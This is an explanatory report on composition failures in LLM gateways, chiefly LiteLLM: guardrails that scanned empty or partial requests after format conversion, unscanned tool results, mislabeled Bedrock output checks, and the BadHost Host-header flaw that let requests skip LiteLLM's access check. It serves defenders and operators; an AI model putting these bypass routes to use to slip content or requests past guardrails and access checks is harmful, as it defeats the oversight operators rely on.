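# Safety properties lost when AI middleware components are composed

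## What an LLM gateway does and why correct parts can make an unsafe whole

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between an organization's applications and the providers of the large language models (LLMs) the applications use. Applications send requests to the gateway instead of directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The gateway checks who is asking, screens the text, picks a model, rewrites the request into the form the model's provider accepts, tries again if the provider fails, and keeps a record. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, puts more than 100 providers behind a single interface.

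Because so much traffic passes through a gateway, it is an obvious place to put guardrails, which are checks that block, change or flag a model's inputs or outputs. But a gateway is a chain of separate programs, and the chain can break a safety rule even though each program meets its own specification or passes its own tests. This is a composition failure. For example, a guardrail that recognizes every credit card number protects nobody on a path where it receives no text.

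### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a customer-service assistant whether an order has shipped. The model issues a tool call, a structured request to run a function, in this case a database lookup. The application runs the lookup and sends the whole conversation back through the gateway with the tool result at the end. The result contains the order's status and the customer's name and email address. The application also asks for streaming, so that the answer arrives in pieces while the model is still producing it. Each component that handles this request works properly only if other components meet certain conditions. Engineers call these conditions assumptions, and they are often unwritten.

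According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway first checks that the caller's key is valid and within its budget, consulting the database only if the cache has no entry. Then it applies rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. This access check relies on the cached entry still being accurate and on later components using the address and model name it approved. In the default setup in Intel's *Inference Request Flow*, two gateways split these jobs. One verifies the caller's identity token, and another, further in, reads the model name from the request body.

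The next step is format conversion, which is needed because providers format conversations differently. OpenAI's chat format can carry the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as a message in the list, while Anthropic's has a separate place for it at the top of the request. A format converter depends on having a rule for every kind of content it may receive, and on the next component reading the text from where the converter put it. LiteLLM does two conversions. One copies the text out of the request so that a guardrail can scan it. The other runs only after the gateway has picked a deployment, and it rewrites the request itself for the provider. Different code therefore produces the text that the guardrail scans and the text that the provider receives.

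The input guardrail takes its list of texts and returns a verdict or a cleaned-up version. It depends on the list containing everything the model will read, including tool results. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* lets operators choose when the check runs. The check can finish before the request leaves the gateway, or it can run alongside the model call while the gateway holds back the answer until the verdict arrives. Running in parallel saves time and still stops a caller from getting an answer to a forbidden question, but it can't keep the customer's email address from the provider, which has already received it.

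The router then determines where the request goes. LiteLLM puts deployments that share a model name into a "model group" and spreads the load across them, treating them as interchangeable. They may well be interchangeable in speed and price, but they may not all have the same filters.

The model call can change a request's content as well as its format. Some providers accept the web address of an image and others need the image data, so LiteLLM downloads the image when necessary (up to 50 megabytes by default) and sends the data. A text filter earlier in the chain could have checked at most the address. The request is still sent on the assumption that its content is what the earlier components approved.

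Two nested functions wrap the call. The inner one retries a failed request on another deployment in the same group. If that doesn't work, the outer one falls back to the next group on the operator's list, which may belong to a different provider. This design assumes that a request fit to send once is fit to send again, and that an error means an outage rather than a refusal. But a guardrail can reject a request by raising an exception, as the examples in LiteLLM's *Modify / Reject Incoming Requests* do, and programs also report timeouts as exceptions, so any code that catches exceptions has to distinguish rejections from timeouts.

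An output guardrail examines the answer on its way back, normally on the assumption that it has the complete text. Streaming breaks that assumption because the answer arrives in pieces. LiteLLM therefore has separate hooks, the points in the path where the gateway calls a guardrail, for complete and streamed replies, plus a third that passes the entire stream to checks that need all of it. If a programmer implements only the hook for complete replies, the check can be correct and still never run on the order request, whose reply is streamed. A check that works piece by piece assumes instead that it can judge a fragment before the rest exists.

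The last step is logging, which runs in the background after the client has its answer. LiteLLM's *Logging* lists destinations such as Langfuse, Datadog and S3 storage, which receive the input, the output and any errors. The logger is built on the assumption that whatever it receives is fit to keep. If a guardrail masked the customer's email address before the model call, the address stays out of the log only if the logger received the masked copy.

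### Four kinds of safety property

To decide whether any of this went wrong, an engineer needs a safety property to check the gateway against. In computer science, a safety property is a statement that must hold on every run, such as "no text reaches the model unscanned". A run is a sequence of events. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at an identifiable event, and later events can't undo the violation. If unscanned text reaches the model at the fourth event, the run is bad, whatever a scanner finds at the ninth. Because one bad run refutes the property, even a million good runs don't prove it.

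Four kinds of safety property matter for gateways.

| Kind | What must hold on every run | How the order request could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All text in scope passes through the guardrail | The tool result goes to the model unscanned |
| Enforcement | After a "block" verdict, the request or reply goes no further | A fallback sends the blocked request to another provider |
| Access | Only permitted callers get through to a model, function or record | A key meant for one model gets an answer from a restricted one |
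| Confidentiality | Private data stays with those entitled to it | The customer's email address turns up in a log |

A gateway can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, LiteLLM's logging-only mode deliberately provides coverage without enforcement. The guardrail scans the request and the reply after the call and records whether it would have blocked them, so a flagged request still reaches the model. Similarly, LiteLLM offers a hook that removes a restricted model from the list callers can view, but a caller who knows the model's name can still use it unless a separate hook rejects the request. According to the documentation, operators should use both hooks.

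The table includes the phrase "in scope" because operators can exclude some content from scanning. For example, LiteLLM has a setting that leaves tool results out of the scan while still sending them to the model. An unscanned tool result is not a failure if the operator chose this narrower coverage, but it is if the operator believes the guardrail scans everything.

### How one part's assumption breaks another's guarantee

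Suppose a gateway has only two components, an extractor that pulls the text out of a request and a guardrail that scans it. The extractor is guaranteed to return all the text in the request's "messages" field, and the guardrail is guaranteed to block any forbidden text it receives. If an application sends a request that keeps the conversation in a field with a different name, the extractor finds no "messages" field and passes the request along unchanged. The guardrail receives no text to scan. Both components have met their guarantees, but the model receives unscanned text.

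LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints*, a guide for programmers, includes a template that returns the request unchanged if the expected field is missing. Programmers following the guide write an extractor for each request format, and the template is harmless as long as each format is paired with the right extractor. But a separate table maps kinds of request to extractors, and neither the extractor nor the guardrail can guarantee that the mapping is correct.

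Testing the parts separately wouldn't expose the gap. The guide's sample test gives the extractor a request with a "messages" field and confirms that the guardrail processed the word "Hello". LiteLLM's architecture file recommends a similar approach for format converters, each of which sits in its own file so that contributors can test and modify it independently, without calling a provider. It also sensibly recommends verifying new features across six provider paths, but a test kept next to an extractor tends to share its author's assumptions about the request format.

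Assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from program verification, lets engineers write down the missing condition. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. If M₁ guarantees A whatever its surroundings do, and M₂ guarantees G given A, then the two together guarantee G. In the example, M₂ is the guardrail, G is "no forbidden text reaches the model", and A is "the list holds all the text that the model will read". The extractor, M₁, guarantees only that "the list holds all the text in the messages field". This is equivalent to A for one request format but not for others, so the proof fails.

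The assumptions a component makes are hard to notice, and so hard to write down. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes building Aesop, a system that generates software-design tools, from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, an event broadcaster and a generator for remote procedure calls. All four had been used in many projects and came with source code. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the first prototype was huge and slow. One of the most serious problems was that the packages made conflicting assumptions about which of them held the main thread of control and so decided what ran next. The team traced almost all its trouble to conflicts like this, which it named architectural mismatch.

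Aesop's mismatches were hard to miss, but a gateway with a mismatch in its safety checks can answer promptly and appear healthy. LiteLLM's documentation describes a case in which an operator's configuration pointed to a class (the definition of a hook handler) instead of an instance (a usable object created from that definition). The configuration loader accepted either, but the code that called hooks used only instances. Older versions started up and served traffic but never ran the operator's hooks, and they gave no error or log message about it. Current versions reject the configuration.

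Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) returned to the subject and found that the problem had persisted and new difficulties had emerged. Two of these apply closely to gateways: components that can't safely trust one another, and systems that reconfigure themselves while running. A fallback reconfigures the system in this way by switching to another model, perhaps from another provider, in the middle of a request.

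Components can conflict even when all their assumptions hold. Telephone companies encountered this problem with optional services. When a line is busy, call waiting plays a tone to the subscriber, while call forwarding on busy sends the caller elsewhere. Each works alone, but on the same line one event triggers two incompatible responses. Researchers call this feature interaction, and guardrails are prone to it too. If one guardrail blocks any request containing a card number and another masks the number and lets the request continue, the outcome can depend on which runs first. LiteLLM's documentation notes that editing a guardrail, even just its description, "no longer reorders guardrail execution". Evidently, in some earlier version, editing a description could have changed whether such a request was blocked or allowed through with the number masked.

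Complete mediation, one of the design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, requires every access or action to pass the check, whatever path it takes. The principle also applies during recovery from a fault, which in a gateway includes retries and fallbacks, and it requires caution about relying on remembered verdicts, such as a cached key. No guardrail can meet this requirement alone, because a guardrail doesn't control which code calls it. The number of paths also grows faster than the number of parts. A gateway with three request formats, two kinds of reply (complete and streamed) and three kinds of attempt (first try, retry and fallback) has eight variants to test one at a time, but eighteen paths to cover. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, lists complete mediation among the principles that "have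 failed to thrive".

### Weak classifiers, hostile components and a lopsided record

Many guardrail failures have nothing to do with composition. Many guardrails contain a classifier, a model or set of patterns that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, and classifiers make mistakes. If a guardrail receives the full text of a forbidden message and passes it, the classifier needs improving. Composition is at fault when forbidden text would get through even if the classifier never made a mistake. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) describe this kind of problem in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* when they write that "current defenses rarely compose".

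A hostile component is a different problem. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, an intruder with stolen GitHub credentials published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM appears often in the public record of composition failures largely because its code, release notes and security advisories are open. The project is also large, and as of October 10, 2026, it reported 92.2 million downloads of its Python package in a month and more than 1,700 contributors. Outsiders can find a fault in its code and later identify the line that fixed it, while the same fault in a closed gateway may be introduced and fixed without leaving any public trace. The number of LiteLLM cases therefore doesn't show whether it is more or less safe than its competitors.

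## Guardrails that scanned an empty or partial request after format conversion

In mid-2026, LiteLLM released two patches for a fault much like the two-component example above. Applications were sending requests in Responses, the newer of OpenAI's two conversation formats. The model received the whole conversation, but the guardrails ran without any text to check. The release notes for one patch, LiteLLM's *v1.91.3*, describe the guardrails as "scanning an empty payload".

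Contributors to LiteLLM reported two related faults the same year. In one, guardrails scanned the user's messages but not the tool results. In the other, a guardrail received the model's entire reply but checked it against the rules for requests. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented any of the three faults.

### Where each format keeps its text

In *LLM-Rosetta*, Ding (2026) compared four providers' request formats and found that they express nearly the same things and differ mostly in field names and nesting depth. Three of the four formats are relevant to this section.

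Chat Completions, OpenAI's older format, puts the conversation in a list called "messages". Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) and a "content" field, which holds either a plain string or a list of parts. A text part stores its text in a "text" field. A tool result is a message with the role "tool".

Anthropic's Messages format also has a "messages" list, but the system prompt has its own field outside the list, and a tool result is a block inside a user message. Text blocks store their text under "text", while tool-result blocks store theirs under "content", which can be a string or another list of blocks.

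The Responses API puts the conversation in an "input" field instead of a "messages" list. The input is either a string or a list of items, with different item types for messages, tool calls and tool results. The developer's instructions can go in a separate "instructions" field.

Suppose a developer's instruction is "Answer briefly" and a user asks when the library opens. The model calls a lookup tool with the argument "Elm Street", and the tool returns "At nine". The sample extractor in LiteLLM's guide for programmers goes through "messages" and takes each "content" field that is a string. If the field is a list, it takes the "text" field of each item. The table shows what the extractor would find in each format.

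| Text | Chat Completions | Anthropic Messages | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer briefly" | `messages[0].content`: found | `system`: missed | `instructions`: missed |
| "When does the library open?" | `messages[1].content`: found | `messages[0].content[0].text`: found | `input[0].content[0].text`: missed |
| "Elm Street" | `messages[2].tool_calls[0].function.arguments`: missed | `messages[1].content[0].input`: missed | `input[1].arguments`: missed |
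| "At nine" | `messages[3].content`: found | `messages[2].content[0].content`: missed | `input[2].output`: missed |

The rule finds three of the four pieces of text in Chat Completions, one in Anthropic's format and none in Responses. Programmers using LiteLLM are supposed to adapt the rule to each format, and the guardrail interface has a separate slot for tool calls, which would cover "Elm Street". But a programmer who adapts the rule incompletely gets no warning, because the sample code skips the guardrail when the list of texts is empty.

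### The Responses failure

LiteLLM passes requests to guardrails in two ways. According to LiteLLM's documentation, Presidio (a detector of personal data) and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails use a translation layer with a separate text extractor for each request format. Other guardrails hook directly into the raw request. The fault was in helper functions that several guardrails share for extracting text. These functions could read Chat Completions requests but returned nothing for Responses requests.

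LiteLLM's *v1.90.4*, the notes for the other patch, lists the eight guardrails that relied on the helpers: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's own enterprise secret detection. LiteLLM's documentation puts at least five of them on the direct route. Most come from different companies, and an operator might well run two in the hope that one would catch what the other missed. On Responses requests, the second would have added nothing because both would have received the same empty text.

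The vendors were badly placed to notice. Fiddler, whose guardrail also plugs into LiteLLM but isn't among the eight, states that it scans only the message text and tool-call arguments that LiteLLM passes to it. A vendor that receives only this content can't tell whether the extractor failed or the message was blank.

After the repair, the helpers recognize messages, tool calls and tool results as items in a Responses request, and they read text parts with any of the three labels that Responses uses ("text", "input_text" and "output_text"). Guardrails that mask text can now mask it in Responses requests too.

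It is harder to establish whether the scan had ever worked. LiteLLM wrote that one patch "restores" coverage and that the other lets guardrails see text "once again", which implies that a later change broke a working version. But the title of the underlying code change, pull request 32542, is "walk Responses-API text taxonomy in shared content helpers", which could equally describe support for a format the helpers had never handled. Neither set of notes names the last version that worked or the change that broke it. A regression is more likely, but the only evidence for it is those two phrases. The difference matters to an operator who wants to know which old requests went unscanned, because a regression would affect only requests made after the breaking change, while a lack of support would affect every Responses request up to the patch.

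Operators also could not assume that a higher version number included the fix. Release 1.90.4 had it but 1.91.2 did not, so a gateway running 1.91.2 could still be sending unscanned text. NewReleases' *pypi litellm 1.93.0*, a copy of a later release's change list, includes the same pull request.

The repair restored the input check, but coverage still differs across formats. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* reports a field-by-field test of the Lakera guardrail on version 1.110.3. For Responses requests, LiteLLM verified that Lakera screens a plain string input and the text blocks in input messages. LiteLLM also sends Lakera the "instructions" field, but a test request with flagged text only in that field still reached the provider. The cause could be LiteLLM's code or how Lakera judges a system message. For Anthropic requests, the check does not cover the separate system prompt.

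Lakera's output check still works only for Chat Completions replies that aren't streamed. It reads the assistant's text from where Chat Completions puts it, but in a sample Responses reply from LiteLLM, the text is in a text part of a message item in the "output" list. LiteLLM now documents these limits, so operators who have read the page can plan around them. They couldn't do that for the empty scans, because the guardrails appeared to be running.

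### The missing tool results

Guardrails can miss text even when each format has its own extractor. Anai-Guo (2026), in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks*, a pull request (a proposed code change), reported that LiteLLM's extractor for Anthropic requests read only the "text" field of each block. It skipped the text in tool results, which is stored under "content". This case is in the bottom row of the Anthropic column in the table.

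A coding agent can read dozens of files in a session, and each file comes back to the model as a tool result. The guardrail did not scan these results, so it could not catch a password or a customer's address in them. Anai-Guo described the effect on guardrails built on the Generic Guardrail API, LiteLLM's interface for outside guardrail services. The faulty extractor is part of the translation layer, so the gap probably affected other guardrails on that layer too.

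The first version of the patch added 18 lines and created a new problem. An automated reviewer pointed out that the extractor now read tool results from "content", but the code that put masked text back still wrote to "text". If a guardrail masked an email address in a tool result, LiteLLM would store the cleaned text in a new, useless field and send the original address to the provider. Anyone watching the guardrail would think the masking had worked. Anai-Guo fixed this the same day by recording three positions for each piece of text: the message, the block within the message and, for tool results, the block within that block.

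Another automated reviewer then found that the new extractor would scan tool results even when operators had chosen to exclude them. LiteLLM's exclusion setting identifies tool results by the role "tool", but Anthropic puts them inside messages with the role "user". The first version also came with no new tests, and existing tests ran only 12.5% of the changed lines, according to a coverage report.

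The pull request was still open on June 3, 2026, when Anai-Guo and the reviewers exchanged these comments. It is unclear whether LiteLLM later merged it or closed the gap another way. LiteLLM's documentation describes a setting for excluding tool results on Anthropic requests, but that setting existed while the extractor was still skipping tool results, so it doesn't show that the gap was closed.

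LiteLLM was still fixing related gaps at the end of the year. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) lists a change in a December 4 development release that makes Presidio scan the arguments of earlier tool calls. The "Elm Street" row of the table covers these arguments, which the sample rule misses in every format.

### A reply checked as if it were a request

In the third case, the guardrail received all the text, but LiteLLM labeled the text incorrectly. Bedrock Guardrails lets an operator set different rules for a model's input and output. For example, an operator might allow customers to type their own names but forbid the model from mentioning anyone's name in a reply. Each call to Bedrock therefore includes a source label, either INPUT or OUTPUT, to indicate which is being checked.

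*fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses* (shivamrawat1, 2026) explained that the function LiteLLM used for complete replies always set the source label to INPUT. Bedrock therefore applied its input rules, and if a reply broke only an output rule, Bedrock recommended no action and the reply went to the user. Streamed replies went through different code that set the label correctly, so an operator who tested a new rule in a streaming chat window would have seen it work.

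This failure shows that the coverage property in the previous section's table can be too weak. All text in scope passed through the guardrail, but the operator needed a narrower property, that the output rules examine every reply.

LiteLLM already had a test that ran this function on a model's reply, but that reply contained only tool calls. With no text to check, the function never contacted Bedrock, so the test passed without using the label. The pull request from shivamrawat1 sets the label according to the direction of the text, wraps the reply in the structure that Bedrock's output check expects, and adds a test for each direction. The pull request was open on April 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether LiteLLM merged it.

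### Conversion losses that only break the application

Format converters often lose content, and most of these losses are unrelated to safety. The gateway loses a protection when the model receives text that the guardrail didn't. If neither receives the text, the application gives a worse answer or fails, but no content has bypassed a check.

The *Provider & CLI Compatibility Matrix* for LLM-Rosetta, the open-source format converter that Ding's paper describes, documents many losses of the second kind. The converter's developers found the faults by running three command-line coding tools through it with a different company's model behind them. For example, images that users pasted into Google's Gemini CLI disappeared because the tool stored them in a field called "inlineData" and the converter looked for "inline_data". The model then answered from the text alone. That is a functional error,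 but a guardrail's extractor that confused the names in the same way would let images through unscanned, which would be a safety loss.

The identifiers that pair tool calls with their results caused a more complicated functional failure. OpenAI and Anthropic reject a request if a tool call has no matching result. Tool calls in the Google format arrived without identifiers, so LLM-Rosetta generated one for each call. Gemini CLI then returned the result with its own identifier. A repair function in LLM-Rosetta found no result matching the call and inserted a placeholder, even though the real result was in the same request. LLM-Rosetta now matches calls and results from Google by function name. In another functional failure, LLM-Rosetta omitted the event that marks the end of a text block, and Anthropic's Claude Code discarded the model's entire reply.

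LiteLLM can also insert placeholders before it converts a conversation to Anthropic's format. *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes this feature, which is off unless the operator turns on a global setting. If a tool call has no result, LiteLLM adds one that reads in part "Tool execution skipped/interrupted by user". It also removes any result whose identifier matches no call and replaces empty messages with a standard sentence.

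Adding the placeholder is mostly harmless. LiteLLM adds it after any guardrail that runs before the model call, so some unscanned text reaches the model, but that text is a fixed sentence containing the tool's name. However, the sentence can be false. LiteLLM lists a wrong identifier as one cause of unexpected placeholders, and in that case the tool did run. LiteLLM deletes the real result, and the model receives a message saying that the user interrupted the tool. If the tool had sent a payment, the model might send it again. A repeated payment breaks none of the four kinds of safety property in the previous section, but it would break a rule such as "no payment runs twice", so whether the lost result is a safety failure or a nuisance depends on the operator.

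Some information is unavoidably lost in conversion because the target format has no place for it. Anthropic's markers for reusing a cached prompt have no equivalent in Google's format, and Google's grounding data, which ties an answer to its sources, has none in Anthropic's. Ding reports that LLM-Rosetta drops both during conversion and records a warning. Losing the cache markers costs money and losing the grounding data makes an answer harder to verify, but neither loss lets anything past a guardrail.

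### One extractor per format, or one format for everything

LiteLLM's translation layer has a separate extractor for each request format and changes the request only to apply any masking. The main advantage is that the provider receives the application's request with every special feature intact.

The main drawback is upkeep. Ding distinguishes nine types of content, including text, images, tool results and a model's written reasoning. Four request formats could therefore need up to 36 rules for finding content, and a guardrail that masks text needs a matching rule for putting each piece back. Providers also keep adding types. For example, LiteLLM's release 1.99.0 added a rule to one of its converters for documents inside Anthropic tool results. A missing rule is harder to notice in an extractor, because everything appears normal, than in a converter, where somebody usually notices that a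 document is missing.

Gateways differ in what they do when they can't put masked text back. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* requires a guardrail service to return exactly as many texts as it received. If a service returns one text per message on a Responses request and the numbers don't match, LiteLLM rejects the request with a server error that names the guardrail. Rejecting the request is safer than what Anai-Guo's first patch would have done. API7's AISIX gateway is more permissive, according to its documentation, *Guardrail Behavior*. On pass-through endpoints, which forward requests in the provider's own format, its built-in guardrail for personal data can't write a mask back. If the operator chose masking, the text goes to the provider unmasked, and API7 tells operators to choose blocking where that isn't acceptable.

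Scanning more of each request can also block harmless requests. Since version 1.103.0, LiteLLM's guardrails on Anthropic requests have scanned the separate system prompt. Claude Desktop sends a long system prompt with every request, and LiteLLM warns that a strict filter for prompt attacks can reject it even when the user's message is harmless. LiteLLM suggests excluding the system prompt from the scan, which leaves it unchecked again.

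The alternative is to convert every request into one internal format and check that. This takes fewer converters when a gateway has to translate between many formats. Converting directly between each pair of four formats takes six two-way converters, while converting through a common format takes four. With ten formats, it's 45 and 10. In Ding's benchmark, going from Chat Completions to Anthropic's format through the common format took 24 to 76 microseconds, against 28 to 34 for LiteLLM's direct conversion. Both add little delay compared with a network round trip, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

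Converting requests faithfully is the harder problem. LLM-Rosetta passes all 1,364 of its tests, but Ding reports only ten tests of conversion between different providers' formats. Ding also acknowledges that tests written alongside the converters may share the converters' assumptions. Round-trip tests, which convert a request to the common format and back, have the same weakness. The image and identifier faults appeared in live sessions with real tools.

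uc4w6c (2025), in *feat*, a draft pull request to LiteLLM, ran into this cost. The plan was to convert Anthropic requests to Chat Completions, run the guardrails, convert the result back to Anthropic's format and send it to the provider. Replies would go through the same steps. The author wanted to control which tools Claude Code could use at their organization. But when replies were streamed, they came out empty, and the author asked the maintainers for help because they couldn't find the cause.

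An empty reply is bad for users, but it is safer than an empty scan. If the gateway builds the provider's request from the version the guardrail checked, any content lost in conversion never reaches the model either. Somebody complains about the missing image or blank answer, and a programmer looks for the bug. If the guardrail instead checks a separately extracted copy, the same mistake lets unscanned content reach the model while the application works normally.

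That advantage disappears if the common format is only a copy for the guardrail to inspect. LiteLLM gives guardrail services a copy of the conversation in OpenAI's chat format but writes any changes back onto the original request. It also offers a setting that sends these services the messages as the client wrote them, including fields and blocks that the chat format doesn't define. This implies that the standard copy can omit such content, while the provider may still receive it. A guardrail attached to LLM-Rosetta could have a similar problem. In one of its two modes, LLM-Rosetta stores provider-specific fields separately so that it can restore them later, and a guardrail that read only the ordinary text would miss them.

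On its pass-through endpoints, AISIX scans the whole request body if it recognizes the format but extracts no text. This fallback can flag material that the operator never meant to check, but it would have given the guardrails something to scan in LiteLLM's Responses failure. It wouldn't have helped with the missing tool results, because the extractor still found the user's own messages and the fallback only runs when no text is found.

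## An access check and a router that read different paths in one request

In 2026, researchers found that LiteLLM's access check could read the wrong address, much as the guardrails in the previous section read the wrong text. The check could treat a request as one for a public route while the router sent it to a protected one. Someone without a key might then reach the routes that operators use to manage keys, users and settings.

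The public catalog of vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2026-48710 in Starlette, a Python framework for building web services, and as CVE-2026-49468 in LiteLLM, which uses Starlette through the FastAPI framework. Much other software also depends on Starlette. InfoQ's *BadHost Vulnerability Exposes AI Agents, Evaluators, and LLM Gateways* (2026) puts Starlette's downloads at 325 million a week.

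### Two records of one path

The client writes a web request's destination in two places. The first line contains the path, such as "/chat/completions", which identifies the function the client wants. The Host header, on a separate line, contains the name of the site, because one server may host several sites.

Starlette's router takes the path from the request's first line and hands the request to the matching code. Starlette also gives programmers the full web address as a single object. Since the client usually doesn't send the full address, Starlette joins the Host header and the path into one string, then splits that string into its parts. With an ordinary Host header, this gives the same path the router used.

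X41 D-Sec, the German security company that reported the flaw, explains it in *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette*. Starlette didn't check that the Host header contained a valid site name. Some punctuation marks in a web address mark where the site name ends and the path begins, so a malformed header could move that boundary and give the rebuilt address a path the client had chosen. The router still used the real path.

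According to LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+*, a helper function took the path from the rebuilt address, and LiteLLM's access check used that path to decide whether the route was public.

Some operators serve the gateway under a prefix such as "/genai", which the check has to remove before it can recognize the route. LiteLLM added the helper to do this after the check had mistaken ordinary requests for admin-only ones. Starlette's address object made the prefix easy to remove. The check already read the rebuilt address before this change, so the helper kept an existing weakness. The helper came with five tests, but none of their requests had headers. Without a Host header to join to the path, the tests couldn't produce a mismatch between the two paths.

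Let *c(r)* be the path that the check reads in request *r*, *d(r)* the path that the router uses, and *P* the set of public routes. The operator needs *d(r)* to be in *P* on every run where the caller has no valid key. For those runs, the check guarantees only that *c(r)* is in *P*. This is enough if *c(r) = d(r)*, but nothing in LiteLLM or Starlette enforced that assumption.

A stricter default wouldn't have closed the gap, because a check that demands a key for everything except a few public routes still admits a request that appears to be for one of those routes. *BadHost*, Hacker News' copy of the website set up by the flaw's discoverers, warns that this puts servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) at particular risk. MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires certain addresses to be public.

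The researchers whom InfoQ quotes describe three layers: web servers that pass on the Host header unchanged, Starlette, which trusts it, and programmers who assume the rebuilt path is safe for access decisions. They conclude that "each component behaves correctly in isolation". That is a little generous, because the HTTP standard restricts what a Host header may contain. X41 D-Sec faults Starlette for not rejecting invalid characters, and one workaround it suggests is a web server that validates the header as the standard requires. But a bad Host header cannot bypass an access check that reads the same path as the router, so the failure still required a combination of components.

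### Discovery, ratings and attacks

X41 D-Sec found the problem on January 27, 2026, while auditing vLLM, an open-source server that runs language models. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security audits of open-source software, managed the audit, and the Alpha-Omega Project sponsored it. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) credits the discovery to manual analysis by a senior security expert at X41 D-Sec. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, a second researcher, nic-lovin, describes reporting the same flaw to Starlette in February. Le The Thang of KCSC and Kim Ngoc Chung of One Mount Group reported the bypass in LiteLLM.

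InfoQ adds that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos missed the flaw, although it found more than 10,000 others in a project called Glasswing. This is weak evidence about what AI can find, because InfoQ doesn't establish that anyone had used Mythos to examine Starlette and the software that depends on it. A person or a model would find it hard to spot the flaw by examining one repository at a time.

Starlette's maintainer proposed a patch on March 1 and released it on May 21, a day before the public advisory. Secwest's *BadHost* criticizes the delay and the failure to warn projects that depend on Starlette. OSTIF is more sympathetic, noting that the maintainer was dealing with many other security reports. It calls the flaw a "responsibility gap" because, without a fix in Starlette, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves.

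The two flaws affect these versions:

| Product | Affected versions | First repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Starlette | 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 1.0.1 | 1.0.1 |
| LiteLLM's proxy server | All before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 |

OSTIF also names vLLM, text-generation servers, most proxies that imitate OpenAI's interface, MCP servers, agent harnesses (the software around a model that runs its tools and applies policy) and dashboards for evaluating models. The BadHost website also lists Google's ADK-Python, Ray Serve and BentoML as potentially affected if someone adds a custom access check to them.

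Some software that includes Starlette is not exposed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates the risk as low in several of the company's own products. OpenShift Lightspeed, for example, attaches its access check to individual functions and uses the rebuilt path only for metrics and response headers. Some other products include Starlette but never use it to serve requests.

The severity ratings vary widely. The maintainer's advisory rates Starlette's flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium, and Red Hat agrees. X41 D-Sec rates it 7, and Secwest reports that the discoverers consider it critical. The official entry for LiteLLM's flaw, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), lists a score of 9.5 and an 8.1 from Red Hat. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) lists it as a 10.

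Some of the difference between the severity scores comes from different versions of the scoring system, but Red Hat and X41 D-Sec also disagree about which systems' damage to count. Red Hat argues that Starlette's flaw grants no access unless an application relies on the rebuilt path. X41 D-Sec scored the flaw as causing no harm to Starlette itself but serious harm to the systems that depend on it. These positions are compatible, and they show how poorly a score for one component describes a composition failure. The medium rating may have slowed patching, as a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ claimed, but the commenter gave no figures.

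Attackers probably combined the Starlette flaw with CVE-2026-42271, which allowed anyone with a valid LiteLLM key to run commands on the server. Microsoft (2026) investigated a LiteLLM gateway where intruders had taken model providers' keys, copied database records and prepared to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft is highly confident that they got in through the exposed gateway but says only that the evidence is "consistent with" a chain of the two flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Horizon3.ai had already shown that the two together removed the need for a key.

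The US cybersecurity agency CISA put the Starlette flaw on its list of exploited vulnerabilities on September 2, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026). LiteLLM's entry contains a CISA assessment from June 23 that found no exploitation. Both entries describe the same bypass, one for Starlette and one for LiteLLM, so an operator who followed only LiteLLM's could have missed the warning.

### One reading for the check and the router

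LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.84.0 by making the helper read the path from the ASGI scope, the record of the request that the web server passes to Starlette. The router uses the same record, so *c(r)* and *d(r)* in the notation above now start from the same value, and a malformed Host header can't make them differ.

Starlette's fix keeps both records and is meant to make them agree. According to GCVE's entry, version 1.0.1 checks the Host header against the standard's grammar for site names. If the header fails this check, Starlette rebuilds the address from the server's name.

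Starlette's approach protects applications that nobody has corrected, which is valuable when there are thousands of them. But it works only if Starlette validates everything that goes into the rebuilt address, and at first it validated the Host header but not the path. OSV's *GHSA-jp82-jpqv-5vv3* (2026) describes a related flaw that let a malformed path change the site name in the rebuilt address. The maintainer fixed it in version 1.3.0. Its severity score was only 3.7, because such a path matches no route and the router returns an error, but code that runs before routing could still read the wrong site name. An access check that reads the path from the scope avoids both problems, and OSTIF calls that "the durable fix".

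The first repair corrected only one helper, and LiteLLM's developers then audited every other place in the proxy that took a route from the rebuilt address. According to LiteLLM's *v1.86.2*, all the code that depends on the path now calls the same helper. It is unclear what each of those places used the route for, or whether an outsider could have exploited any of them. Moving them all was still worthwhile, because a later change to one copy of the logic could have brought the disagreement back.

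Following the audit, LiteLLM recommends 1.84.3, 1.85.2, 1.86.2 or the patched release 1.83.10-stable.patch.3 for complete mitigation, but the official entry lists only versions before 1.84.0 as affected. A scanner that follows the entry literally would approve 1.84.0, which lacks the later hardening, and could flag the patched 1.83.10 release, which has it.

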